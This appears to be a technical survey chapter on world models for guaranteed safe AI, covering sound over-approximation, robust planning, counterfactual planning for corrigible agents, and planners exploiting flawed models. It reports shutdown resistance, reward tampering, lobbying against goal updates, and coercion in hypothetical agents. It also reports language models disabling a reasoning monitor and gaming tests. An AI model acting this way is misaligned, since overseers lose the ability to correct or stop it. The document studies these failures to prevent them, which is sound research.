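Programs that calculate with ranges lose track of how quantities are related in the same way. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a simple program subtracts the largest possible value from the smallest and the smallest from the largest, and reports a range from −1 to 1. Over thousands of operations, such errors can make the final range useless. Better proof methods keep track of these relationships, and AI systems that are good at finding proofs should help considerably. But better proofs cannot narrow a range that is wide because measurements are missing, for example of the brakes.

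### Planning against the worst case

Such a range is an example of *nondeterminism*. The model lists possible outcomes without giving them probabilities, and the verifier has to account for all of them. This is different from assuming that all values in the range are equally likely. If the cart has 16 m to stop and every deceleration between 2.5 and 5 m/s² is equally likely, it has a 25% chance of hitting the wall. If engineers know only the range, the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%.

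People often know a range for a probability but not its exact value. For example, they might have records showing that the floor is wet on between one run in 10,000 and one in 1,000. A set of probability distributions can express this range, and the verifier uses the worst distribution in the set. If the cart crashes only when the floor is wet, the verifier can certify that the chance of a crash is at most one in 1,000.

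The standard tool for planning with such sets is the robust Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people seldom know these probabilities exactly, because they usually estimate them from data. The robust version replaces the fixed probabilities with a set 𝒫 of candidates. The planner then solves

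max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P),

where R is the expected reward of policy π if P is correct. Researchers describe this as a game in which the planner picks a policy and an opponent called nature picks the probabilities that hurt it most.

For example, a warehouse robot can take a short route or a long one. The best estimate of its chance of getting stuck is 2% on the short route and 4% on the long one. But few robots have used the short route, so its true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, while the range for the long route is 3% to 5%. An ordinary planner chooses the short route because 2% is less than 4%. A robust planner compares the worst cases, 10% and 5%, and chooses the long one. It can guarantee that the chance of getting stuck is at most 5%, but if the best estimates are right, its robots get stuck twice as often as they would on the short route.

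The planner's guarantee also depends on which combinations nature may choose. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give an example with two actions, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. The planner does not know which is which, but it can pick one at random, watch the result and use the successful action from then on. Comparing this model with two looser models of the same situation shows how allowing for more possibilities weakens the guarantee. Grand-Clément discounts later rewards, but counting all rewards equally over ten rounds makes the comparison easier.

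| What the model allows | Expected successes in ten rounds that a planner can guarantee |
|---|---|
| One action always succeeds and the other always fails | 9.5 |
| One action succeeds with an unknown probability p and the other with probability 1 − p | 5 |
| Each action has its own unknown probability of success | 0 |

The model in the middle row allows p to be one half, in which case experience does not help. The model in the last row allows both actions to fail every time. All three models are sound if the first row describes the real situation, so soundness alone does not make a model useful.

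The last row has a property called rectangularity, meaning that nature can choose separately for each state and action. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that this freedom makes the results more cautious, while restricting it makes them less cautious but harder to compute. Grand-Clément shows that when the choices can be linked in arbitrary ways, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large problems. Builders may therefore have to accept an overly cautious model because a tighter one is too hard to compute with.

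The sets can also be wrong. Builders often make them by putting a confidence interval around each estimated probability. A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in 20, so in a model with 100 such intervals, about five will miss. Builders can widen the intervals until it is very likely that all of them contain the true values, but this makes the plans even more cautious, and the intervals can still be wrong if future conditions differ from those in which the data were collected.

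### People as a set of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat people in the same way. They doubt that a readable model could predict human behaviour accurately, since such a model would itself amount to a generally intelligent system. Instead, the world model would give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to show that the plan is safe for every behaviour in the set. The set can be simple because nobody needs to predict which behaviour a person will choose.

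Roboticists already do this for bodily movement. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), a robot's software predicts a region for each of a person's joints, with a margin for error, and then expands each region at 2.0 m/s, a speed taken from an international safety standard. After a tenth of a second, a region has grown by 20 cm in every direction. A verifier can check that the robot stays away from everywhere any part of the body could have reached. The model leaves out the person's intentions, which aren't needed to avoid a collision.

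How much such a model slows the cart depends on how close people are. Suppose the cart has to be at rest before anyone could step into its path, its brakes may deliver as little as 2.5 m/s², and it reacts instantly. A person 2 m from its path who moves at up to 2 m/s can be in the way after one second, so the cart can pass at no more than 2.5 m/s. If people stand half a metre away, as they do on a busy pavement, the limit falls to about 0.6 m/s, which is slower than walking. Human drivers go much faster because they assume that pedestrians will not suddenly jump out, although occasionally one does.

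Researchers are trying to reduce this excess caution with systems that learn about people during an encounter. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) studies safety filters, components that override actions that fail their safety checks, for vehicles that estimate what others will do. In a simulated encounter with a pedestrian, its verification method certified a filter that was substantially less restrictive than one from a standard statistical method. The result is encouraging, but simulated pedestrians behave as programmed, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a real street.

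Physical limits, such as how fast a person can move, help to rule out some outcomes, but they are of little use for a system that affects people by talking to them. A model that allows for any reaction to any sentence is certainly sound, but under it no sentence could be verified as safe, so a chatbot could not speak. To certify anything, the model's builders would have to exclude some reactions, and psychology offers no limit on reactions comparable to a maximum walking speed.

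### The claim that nothing else matters

It is debatable whether a sound over-approximation is an idealization. The statement that the brakes deliver between 2.5 and 5 m/s² of deceleration may be true. The model also allows for things that never happen, such as a braking force that jumps up and down a thousand times a second, so it is false if read as a list of what can happen. But the safety proof requires only that nothing outside the list will happen, and that can be true. On Jones's distinction, a model that allows for the effects of brake wear without describing the wear is an abstraction rather than an idealization.

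The model still rests on a false assumption about which variables matter. In it, the cart's next position and speed depend only on its present position and speed, the controller's action, and a deceleration within the stated range. A push from behind, a steep slope, or someone moving the wall would violate this assumption. Because the builders know that such things happen, the assumption is an idealization in the full sense.

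Modelers can allow for individual exceptions. If the floor may slope downhill enough to take 0.5 m/s² off the braking, they can lower the minimum braking deceleration from 2.5 to 2 m/s² and accept a stopping distance of 25 m. But they cannot add "and anything else that might push the cart", because the minimum would then fall to zero or below and no plan that moves the cart would pass. Every model that certifies a moving cart excludes something that could happen, so people need evidence from outside the model that the excluded events are impossible or rare enough to accept.

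Even a proof of soundness does not provide that evidence, because the formula compares the model with the real dynamics f, and nobody has a formula for everything that can happen to a real cart. Mathematicians can prove that a simple model allows for everything in a more detailed one, such as a physical theory of friction, but the same question then arises for the detailed model. Dalrymple and colleagues think that current physics is accurate enough in many domains for this to work. They suggest that the specification also require the system to stay within the conditions where the theory holds, such as level floors for the cart. This is sensible for limits the system can respect by itself, but it does not stop people from pushing the cart. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends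 on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

### The dispute over open settings

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, thinks this difficulty undermines the broader ambitions of guaranteed safe AI. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach has only moved the problem "around a bit". Supporters of the approach still have to convince others that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time examining possible threats directly.

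The main example is DNA synthesis. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, both co-authors of the 2024 paper, had proposed that machines that make DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists do not even know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

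Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, answers that a sound model has to be accurate but need not be precise. A model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. Similarly, showing that a virus is harmless doesn't require predicting how often an infected person will cough. Ammann suggests checking every protein that the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone. Ammann accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies and that nobody can yet carry it out.

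This answers the objection that a world model has to be exact, but it does not show that anyone can find limits that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. To promise that the room stays below 50 degrees, someone has to know what could heat it. The model in the virus example assumes that a virus can get in only by means of a single pair of proteins, so it would miss two viral proteins that work only together. It also covers only infection, but a DNA sequence can be dangerous because it codes for a toxin. Like the cart model, this one assumes that nothing else matters, but that assumption is much harder to support in biology.

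Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that the problem has only moved is also hasty, because moving a problem can make it easier. Engineers can test whether worn brakes on a wet floor still deliver 2.5 m/s², and a proof then covers every speed and distance in the model. Without the proof, they would have to test all those combinations on the track. The method helps wherever the weaker premise is easier to check than the safety claim.

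In response to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration project. Hatfield-Dodds also objected that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. This seems a fair criticism of the broadest claims, but Ammann does not defend those and considers the method unsuitable for chatbots and for most problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann sees its main uses in areas like power grids and supply chains, and argues that securing critical infrastructure would by itself reduce the danger from AI. The two therefore disagree mainly about how far the method can extend beyond software and simple machines.

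The demonstrations available by late 2026 are mostly of small physical systems. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a language model planned tasks for a four-legged robot and a small robot car, and a separate program passed on a movement command only after checking the set of places the robot could reach. The tests included a person walking through the workspace. This is recognisably the gatekeeper design, but the paper states that it is not a formal safety certification and guarantees nothing outside the tested conditions. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a formally verified supervisor that can intervene when a robot's other software makes a mistake. Its guarantees apply mainly to the supervisor's own decisions, and the paper lists idealized models and the lack of real-world tests among the threats to its results.

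For richer settings, such models are still a goal. ARIA's programme page describes sound over-approximation of a wide range of domains as an aim of its theory teams. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026 likewise presents models with sets of probabilities as a goal for its applied projects. Ammann's argument therefore has good support where safety depends on a few measurable quantities, but nobody has yet produced the demonstration in an open setting that Hatfield-Dodds asked for.

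Hatfield-Dodds has also bet one of the paper's authors $10,000 to $1,000 on a simpler case. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has designed a mechanical lock with a proof that it cannot be picked and made at least three copies of the lock. If someone has, experts get until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. A lock has few moving parts and its physics is well understood, but the proof would have to allow for every tool anyone might push into the keyhole.

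## Planning in a model that is false on purpose

The builders of a sound over-approximation put up with its extra possibilities because they cannot rule them out, and would gladly have a more accurate model. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes planning with falsehoods that nobody should ever correct, because the safety of the system depends on them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at solving problems in general.)

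The aim is to keep a capable AI agent under control. Holtman assumes that people will always describe its goals imperfectly, so they need a way to stop the agent or change those goals. But almost any goal gives the agent a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is switched off.

### The learning world and the planning world

Holtman describes each agent with two diagrams, one of a *learning world* and one of a *planning world*. The agent acts in the learning world, which is normally the real world, and at each step records the state, its action and the next state. A learning algorithm turns this record into a function L, which predicts the probability of each next state after a given action. The planning world is a simulated future that starts from the current state and follows L's predictions. The agent computes which policy would earn the most reward in the planning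 world, takes that policy's first action in the real world, and builds a new planning world for the next step.

In an ordinary planner, the planning world is as accurate as L allows. Holtman changes the structure around L by hand, for example how long the future lasts or which reward function applies. A practical advantage is that nobody has to find where a learned model represents a stop button, which may be in several places that are hard to find.

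Holtman also distinguishes between a model used as a theory and a model used as a specification. Suppose that in a model of a dice game, the score is the sum of two dice, and a player throws two ones but writes down 12. This refutes the model if it is a theory of the game, but if it is a specification, the player has broken the rules. The planning world is part of a specification. It prescribes what the agent has to compute, so no observation of the real world can refute it. L, however, is still a theory and can be wrong.

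### A planner that looks only a few steps ahead

The simplest of Holtman's agents runs indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, as though the world ended there. If a step is a day and N is 10, the agent has no reason to spend resources on anything that pays off only in a month, such as acquiring power for later use. This makes its actions easier for people to interpret, and mistakes in how the reward function values the distant future do no immediate harm. Many ordinary planners also have a short horizon, but their designers chose it to save computation and would extend it on a faster computer.

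The agent keeps every incentive whose reward arrives within N steps. For example, if someone is likely to press the stop button tomorrow, the agent still has a reason to block it today. The agent also forgoes useful long-term investments.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to training, without a planning world. Their method usually rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, but never for its actual later consequences. They prove, for a causal diagram of this training, that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval, by manipulation if necessary.

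In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA it earned less reward, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because it may also prevent them from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

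### A planner whose stop button does nothing

Another of Holtman's agents has an emergency stop button. In the real world, pressing it puts the agent into a mode in which it does nothing, but in the planning world the agent carries on working. L may correctly predict when someone will press the button, and the planning world misrepresents only the effect of pressing it.

Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days. It can spend the first day blocking access to the button. If it doesn't, someone will press the button at the end of the fourth day.

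| Model used for planning | Paperclips if the agent leaves the button alone | Paperclips if it blocks the button first |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 40 | 90 |
| Planning world in which the button does nothing | 100 | 90 |

An agent that plans with the accurate model blocks the button, but Holtman's agent leaves it alone because, in its model, blocking it would lose a day's production and gain nothing. Someone then presses the real button, and the agent stops after making 40 paperclips.

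This removes what Holtman calls the direct incentive to resist the button, but indirect incentives remain. An agent might find it could make more paperclips by threatening to kill anyone who refuses to help. If L predicts human behaviour well, such threats will work better in the planning world once people cannot reach the button, presumably because people who think they can stop the agent are harder to intimidate. The agent then has a reason to block the button.

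Holtman proposes that human overseers should watch for this and reach the button first. If they always do so in the planning world, the agent gains nothing by trying. The agent also stops automatically after a fixed time, or when its expected reward in the planning world exceeds a limit, which would suggest that it has become too powerful. A promising plan for coercion might push the expected reward over the limit and stop the agent before it acts, but the reward might also stay just below the limit.

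The agent could also build other agents. It would have no reason to give them stop buttons, and Holtman regards the problem of stopping them as unsolved. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) describes the same weakness in a related method, whose agents do not prepare for shutdown. That lack of preparation can be dangerous in itself. A crane controller that plans as though nobody will stop it might begin a long lift just before someone stops it, and leave the load hanging.

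### A planner that ignores future changes to its goals

People may prefer to correct an agent's goals instead of stopping it. Holtman therefore gives the agent a terminal through which people can upload a new reward function at any time. This is dangerous if the agent's planning world is accurate. In Holtman's example, the agent can make 10 paperclips or use the terminal itself to upload a reward function that gives a reward of 10^10,000 at every step. It chooses the terminal, and would fight people for control of it even with a 1% chance of winning.

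In the safer version, the planning world applies the current reward function to the whole future, even if someone enters a different one later. Tampering with the signal would therefore mean making 10 fewer paperclips for no gain. The terminal's metal and spare parts are still useful for making paperclips, so Holtman recommends placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a supply nearby that is easier to get.

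Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, had already simulated an agent with the same behaviour. In the simulation, the agent runs a car factory and at first earns twice as much reward for a petrol car as for an electric one. After its sixth step, people upload a reward function that penalises petrol cars. The agent can delay this update by diverting a tenth of its production to lobbying. An ordinary agent lobbied, and with enough influence it postponed the update forever. The agent that planned as though its goals would never change did not lobby at any level of influence.

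The agent also made poor decisions about the future. In one run it stopped production to build equipment for petrol cars just before the update, and never used it. In another it skipped maintenance on the equipment for electric cars, which later broke and left the factory idle. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to civil servants who keep granting subsidies under the old rules until the day the rules change. The agent did the maintenance when the designers added a penalty for losing the ability to make electric cars, but they had to know in advance which ability people would need.

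Another simulation shows that one falsehood can have unexpected effects in an otherwise accurate model. Holtman allowed the people to disable the petrol equipment by force if the factory ignored their update for three steps. The real agent obeys the update, so this never happens, but in its simulated future it keeps making petrol cars and the people attack. Delaying the update delays the simulated attack, so at moderate levels of influence the agent lobbied in the real world. At high levels it stopped lobbying, apparently because it could hold off the attack within the simulated future instead.

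### Why correcting the falsehood would be dangerous

Correcting a good Galilean idealization leaves its results largely intact, but correcting the false assumptions in Holtman's planning world removes the safety they provide. If designers give that world a working stop button, blocking the button becomes the best plan again, as in the paperclip example.

The agent's indifference to the button is real for as long as its computer keeps using the false model to choose real actions, because the model's falsehood then helps to cause the agent's behaviour. Earman's principle would imply that the indifference is not genuine, but that principle is about whether a result in a model also describes something outside it, not about the effects of using the model.

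L does fit the usual pattern, since correcting its errors generally makes the agent safer. If L wrongly predicts that pressing the button will blow up the factory, the agent has a reason to guard the button again. A less obvious error can arise if the agent learns, from observation or from design documents on the internet, how its own computer turns sensor readings into commands. L might then predict a robot arm's movements by simulating that computer, without using the action that the planner is considering. This L would match every past observation, because the real computer did issue the arm's commands, but it could bring the real stop mechanism back into the planning world. Holtman expects random exploratory actions and a preference for simpler models to prevent this in most cases, but a random action might also damage the safety equipment.

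### What the proofs cover

Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a feature of the planning world if setting that feature to any other value does not change the best achievable reward. An agent is indifferent to a feature whenever the diagram has no causal path from an action through that feature to a reward. Future signals from the terminal meet this condition.

Holtman's earlier paper proves that the agent always takes the same action as one whose current reward function could never change. A similar result holds for a learning version that looks a limited number of steps ahead, from the moment it starts running, however little it has learned. Both results concern how the agent chooses its actions, and neither limits the harm those actions do.

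The proofs also assume that nothing can damage the agent's computer. Holtman therefore suggests keeping the real computer in a separate building, surrounded by five metres of monitored empty space. The agent would lose reward for any intrusion detected there. If the penalty is 200 times the most the agent could gain by tampering, the agent should expect to lose by tampering even if it has a 99% chance of avoiding detection.

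This calculation also relies on L. Holtman imagines that the agent paints pink polka dots on a robot, and that L, which has no data on such robots, wrongly puts the chance of detection at 0.027% per step. The expected penalty for one step is then only about 5% of the possible gain, so the agent may send the robot in.

The planning world is also unsuitable for certifying outcomes. It predicts 100 paperclips when the agent will make 40, and it may show the crane setting down a load that will actually be left hanging. The gatekeeper that Dalrymple described would have to check such an agent's plans in a second model that includes the shutdown. Guaranteed safe AI uses results about a model to draw conclusions about the world. This requires the model to allow for what really happens, and Holtman's method deliberately uses a model that doesn't.

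### Cutting a single path of influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend this kind of falsehood to other parts of the world. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward function for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm, as with political beliefs. Their agent values an action only for the effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate this value, designers replace the delicate part with an estimate of how it would develop if the agent took some default action.

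In a small example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10. If the designers calculate rewards as though the person always stays on the short path, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

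Holtman's terminal can be seen as a special case in which the reward signal is the delicate part and designers hold it at its current value. Engineers built that signal and know where it enters the model. But when the delicate part is people's beliefs, designers would need to know how those beliefs would have changed if the agent had acted differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot generally reveal such effects beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

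Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control the delicate part of its environment, but it may still change it as a side effect. In a simulated recommendation system, their method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if unintended influence is harmless, a condition they call stability and consider hard to prove. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) supports this distinction by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome, in a formal sense, only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its reward, so cutting that path prevents the agent from influencing the outcome intentionally but still allows side effects.

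### Later work on accepting shutdown

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that Holtman's 2020 design needs a model that leaves out the agent or the shutdown signals. This is partly right, because Holtman's model contains the signals but places the agent's computer outside the world. Hudson puts the falsehood in the reward instead. The agent can refuse any update to its goals at no cost, and its reward for an action a is

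Q(s, a while refusing updates) + δ if it accepts updates,

where Q is the expected value under the original goal in state s and δ is a small bonus. The agent earns the value that refusing would have had, plus a bonus for not refusing. Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, this removes the incentive to avoid updates without reducing performance before the first update request. Ways of preventing updates that cost nothing at all are an exception, so designers have to make sure that interference is always at least slightly costly.

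Testing whether real systems have such incentives is harder. *ShutdownMod* (2026) measures whether AI agents comply with a shutdown request once it arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as compliant. Hudson came closer to testing whether models would prevent a shutdown by giving three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, although they still cheated in about 92% of cases. Hudson changed only the prompt and left for future work whether training can instil such a goal.

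## When a proof says nothing about the real world

Holtman's agents plan in a model that their designers know is wrong about the stop button. A verifier's world model can be just as wrong without anyone noticing. Every step of a proof may then be correct even though the guarantee is *vacuous*, meaning that it rules out no real harm. This can happen in at least four ways, and each needs its own test.

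### Harms that the model cannot describe

The cart's model contains only a distance to the wall and a speed. Suppose someone is standing 3 m in front of the wall. The cart brakes 12 m from the wall and would stop 2 m short of it, as proved, but on the way it hits the person at about 3.2 m/s. Nobody could have written a specification that forbids hitting the person, because a specification can refer only to what is in the model.

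To find such gaps, the builders can list the accidents they want to prevent and try to describe each one in the model's terms. A stricter test is to look for a harmless situation and a harmful one that correspond to the same state of the model, since no specification written for that model can permit the first and forbid the second. One such pair is a cart 3 m from the wall on an empty floor and a cart 3 m from the wall with a person under its wheels.

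Learned models may contain gaps that are harder to spot. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in ways that affect which action is safe. For example, a model trained only to predict delivery times might leave out people who have never delayed a delivery.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) describes a proof that covered only a narrow set of failures. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA's engineers used a verification tool to show that internal bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The proof did not cover the descent, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, flawless software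 would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 40%, which is well worth having but far from a guarantee of a safe landing.

Some harms are hard to describe in any model. A commenter on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. The same sentence can inform one listener and manipulate another, so a model that represents only the sentences would fail the test of pairs.

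### Assumptions that fail on site

The cart's guarantee applies only if the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s². On a wet floor they deliver less, so the proof guarantees nothing about where the cart will stop.

The test for each assumption is to ask what measurement would show it is false and whether anyone takes that measurement where the cart runs. Brake tests in a dry hall in June are weak evidence of how well the cart will brake in a loading bay in November.

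People easily overlook the assumption that the machine they are using is the one described in the proof. Dickson imagines a DNA synthesizer sold with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. The buyer would have to confirm that its circuits match the design, with no manufacturing defects or hidden backdoors. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine running it.

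### Conditions that never arise

Suppose engineers add a person sensor to the cart and the rule "whenever the sensor detects a person, the cart brakes at the next step". While working on the brakes, they switch the sensor signal off in the model and forget to switch it back on. The verifier will now accept any controller, even one that speeds up when the sensor detects a person, because the rule never applies in the model.

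Hardware designers know this problem from *model checking*, in which a program examines every state a model can reach and reports whether a property always holds. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa defined vacuity in a way that a program can test. A property is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other statement never changes whether the property holds in the model.

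Instead of trying every replacement for "the cart brakes at the next step" in the braking rule, engineers can replace it with something impossible, such as "1 equals 2". That version of the rule is the hardest to satisfy, so if it still holds, the rule would hold with anything else in that place.

| Rule | Model in which the sensor works and the controller brakes | Model in which the sensor signal is always off |
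|---|---|---|
| Whenever the sensor detects a person, the cart brakes at the next step | Holds | Holds |
| Whenever the sensor detects a person, 1 equals 2 | Fails | Holds |

The original rule passes in both models, and only the altered rule exposes the dead sensor. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to richer specification languages and called for examining the parts of each formula more closely. For example, in the rule "whenever the sensor detects a person and the cart is moving, the cart brakes", the engineers can also delete "and the cart is moving". If the rule still holds, that condition makes no difference in the model, and they should find out why.

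Beer and colleagues reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's surroundings. These claims summarize practical experience rather than a controlled count, but they come from specialists in digital circuits, which are far easier to model than a warehouse. With later algorithms, thorough checks for vacuous passes take very little computation, so there is little excuse for leaving them out.

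In the most extreme case, a model's assumptions contradict one another. Suppose one engineer writes that the brakes always deliver at least 5 m/s², and another that they never deliver more than 4 m/s². No course of events satisfies both assumptions, so any claim about every course of events in the model is true, including the claim that the cart never moves. An AI system that searches for proofs may well find this contradiction first, because it makes every proof short. The builders can guard against this by checking that the model allows recorded runs of the real cart, including some in which a person stepped in front of it.

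Vacuity detection compares the specification only with the model, so a model with a working sensor and a floor that is always dry would pass even if the real floor is sometimes wet.

### Plans that achieve nothing

If a model allows for brakes that do nothing, the only plan that can be proven safe is to leave the cart parked, which was already safe. A proof that the chance of a crash is at most 100% is uninformative for a similar reason. Builders can test for this problem by requiring that at least one plan that completes the task, such as crossing the hall within a minute, can be proven safe in the model.

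This matters most when a specification measures harm against inaction. Dalrymple's sample specification for the ARIA programme counted harm only to people who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. A controller that does nothing therefore meets the specification by definition, even though doing nothing in a power grid might black out a hospital. The specification would also need to require a steady power supply.

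### Why search makes omissions worse

A gap in the model can do much more damage when a planner chooses the best-scoring plan than when it chooses at random, because the gap can make an unsafe plan score best. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 possible routes, and 20 of them run beneath loose racks that the model leaves out. The staff know about the racks and stay away, so these routes are the emptiest and fastest. The planner will almost always choose one of them, even though a test on random routes would find 98% of them safe.

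Selection also magnifies errors that have nothing to do with danger. Suppose that 1,000 plans all have the same true value V, and that the model gives plan i the score

V + σeᵢ,

where the errors eᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are correct on average, but the planner picks the plan with the largest error. A single draw exceeds 3.2 about once in 1,450 times, so there is roughly an even chance that at least one of 1,000 draws does. The expected value of the largest error is also about 3.2, so the planner overrates its chosen plan by about 3.2σ. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

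| Equally good plans compared | Expected overrating of the best-looking one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The overrating grows slowly, but it can ruin a safety check. Suppose the errors in the model's predicted stopping distances have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and that under each of 1,000 plans the cart needs 1 m more than the available space to stop. Each plan has only a 2.3% chance of passing the check, but about 23 of the 1,000 will pass, so a planner that searches all of them can find an unsafe plan that the check accepts.

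Plans differ in quality, so part of a high score reflects real quality. If the plans' true values and the model's errors are normally distributed with variances τ² and σ², then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of one plan's lead over another is real. Early in a search, the plans' true values differ widely, so most of the lead is real. Later, the remaining plans have nearly equal true values, so the planner ranks them mainly by the model's errors, and a longer search can make the result worse.

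With a sound over-approximation, every plan that passes verification is safe, however many plans the planner has tried. But search can find unsafe plans that pass if the model is unsound, as it is whenever it omits something dangerous.

### Experiments with learned models

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested planners that searched in world models learned from images. One task was to steer a simulated agent through a door in a wall to a goal, with 148 combinations of start and goal. In each round, the planner generated 300 action sequences and kept the 30 that the model predicted would end closest to the goal. It then generated the next 300 to be similar to those 30. The experimenters ran the current plan in the simulator after every round to see when the search began to do harm.

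The share of problems solved rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. Of the 122 problems that the planner solved in some round, its final plan failed on 64. In round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans was real, compared with 44% in round 20.

They traced these failures to an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model's predictions were normal by the usual measure of accuracy, but they underestimated how far actions would move the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. After the experimenters corrected the positions and retrained the model, the success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

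The failed plans were hard to recognise in advance. Their predicted endings looked almost as realistic as real scenes, and none of the warning scores the experimenters tried reliably separated failures from successes. Restricting the actions to the range seen in training raised success on this task to 52%. It did not help on a task with a robot arm, because the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly.

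A common remedy is to penalise uncertain predictions. The designers train several models and penalise plans where the models disagree, since they are likely to disagree most where they have seen little data. With five models, this raised success on the wall task from 39% to 61%. The gain was probably limited in part because models trained on the same faulty positions share the same error and therefore agree on it. A different check raised success to 76%. A small network estimated which actions led from each predicted scene to the next, and the planner penalised plans whose actions did not match.

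The effect varied across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six it failed on at most 8%. Replanning also helped. The ordinary planner solved 88% of the wall problems when each search stopped after ten rounds and the agent could make a second plan after carrying out the first. That is reassuring for a robot that can try again, but a second plan can't help after a fatal collision.

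*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found less evidence of exploitation. All its planners overestimated their plans by a similar amount, about 2 units of reward, which the paper attributes to how the value estimates were trained. The error grew slightly with longer plans. Adding a gradient-based optimizer to random sampling did not appear to increase exploitation. How badly a planner exploits a model therefore has to be measured case by case.

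Other researchers change the training data or the way plans are generated. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes running the planner, observing what its plans actually lead to, and retraining the model on the results. This targets the model errors that the plans rely on, but it requires carrying out doubtful plans, preferably in a simulator. *CriticJEPA* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and improves control by changing how the system proposes and judges plans.

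None of these remedies makes an imperfect model rank all plans correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. It proves that if the planner can vary its policy freely within even a small range, any two models that rank policies differently are exploitable, unless one of them rates all policies as equal. Models with different rankings must already disagree about some pair of policies, so the theorem adds only that the disagreements cannot all be cases where one model rates two policies as equal and the other does not. The reversals may also be tiny.

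The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before a large reversal becomes possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, let δ be the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event at the next step, and let ε be the largest reversal that people will tolerate. The safe horizon is then

H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

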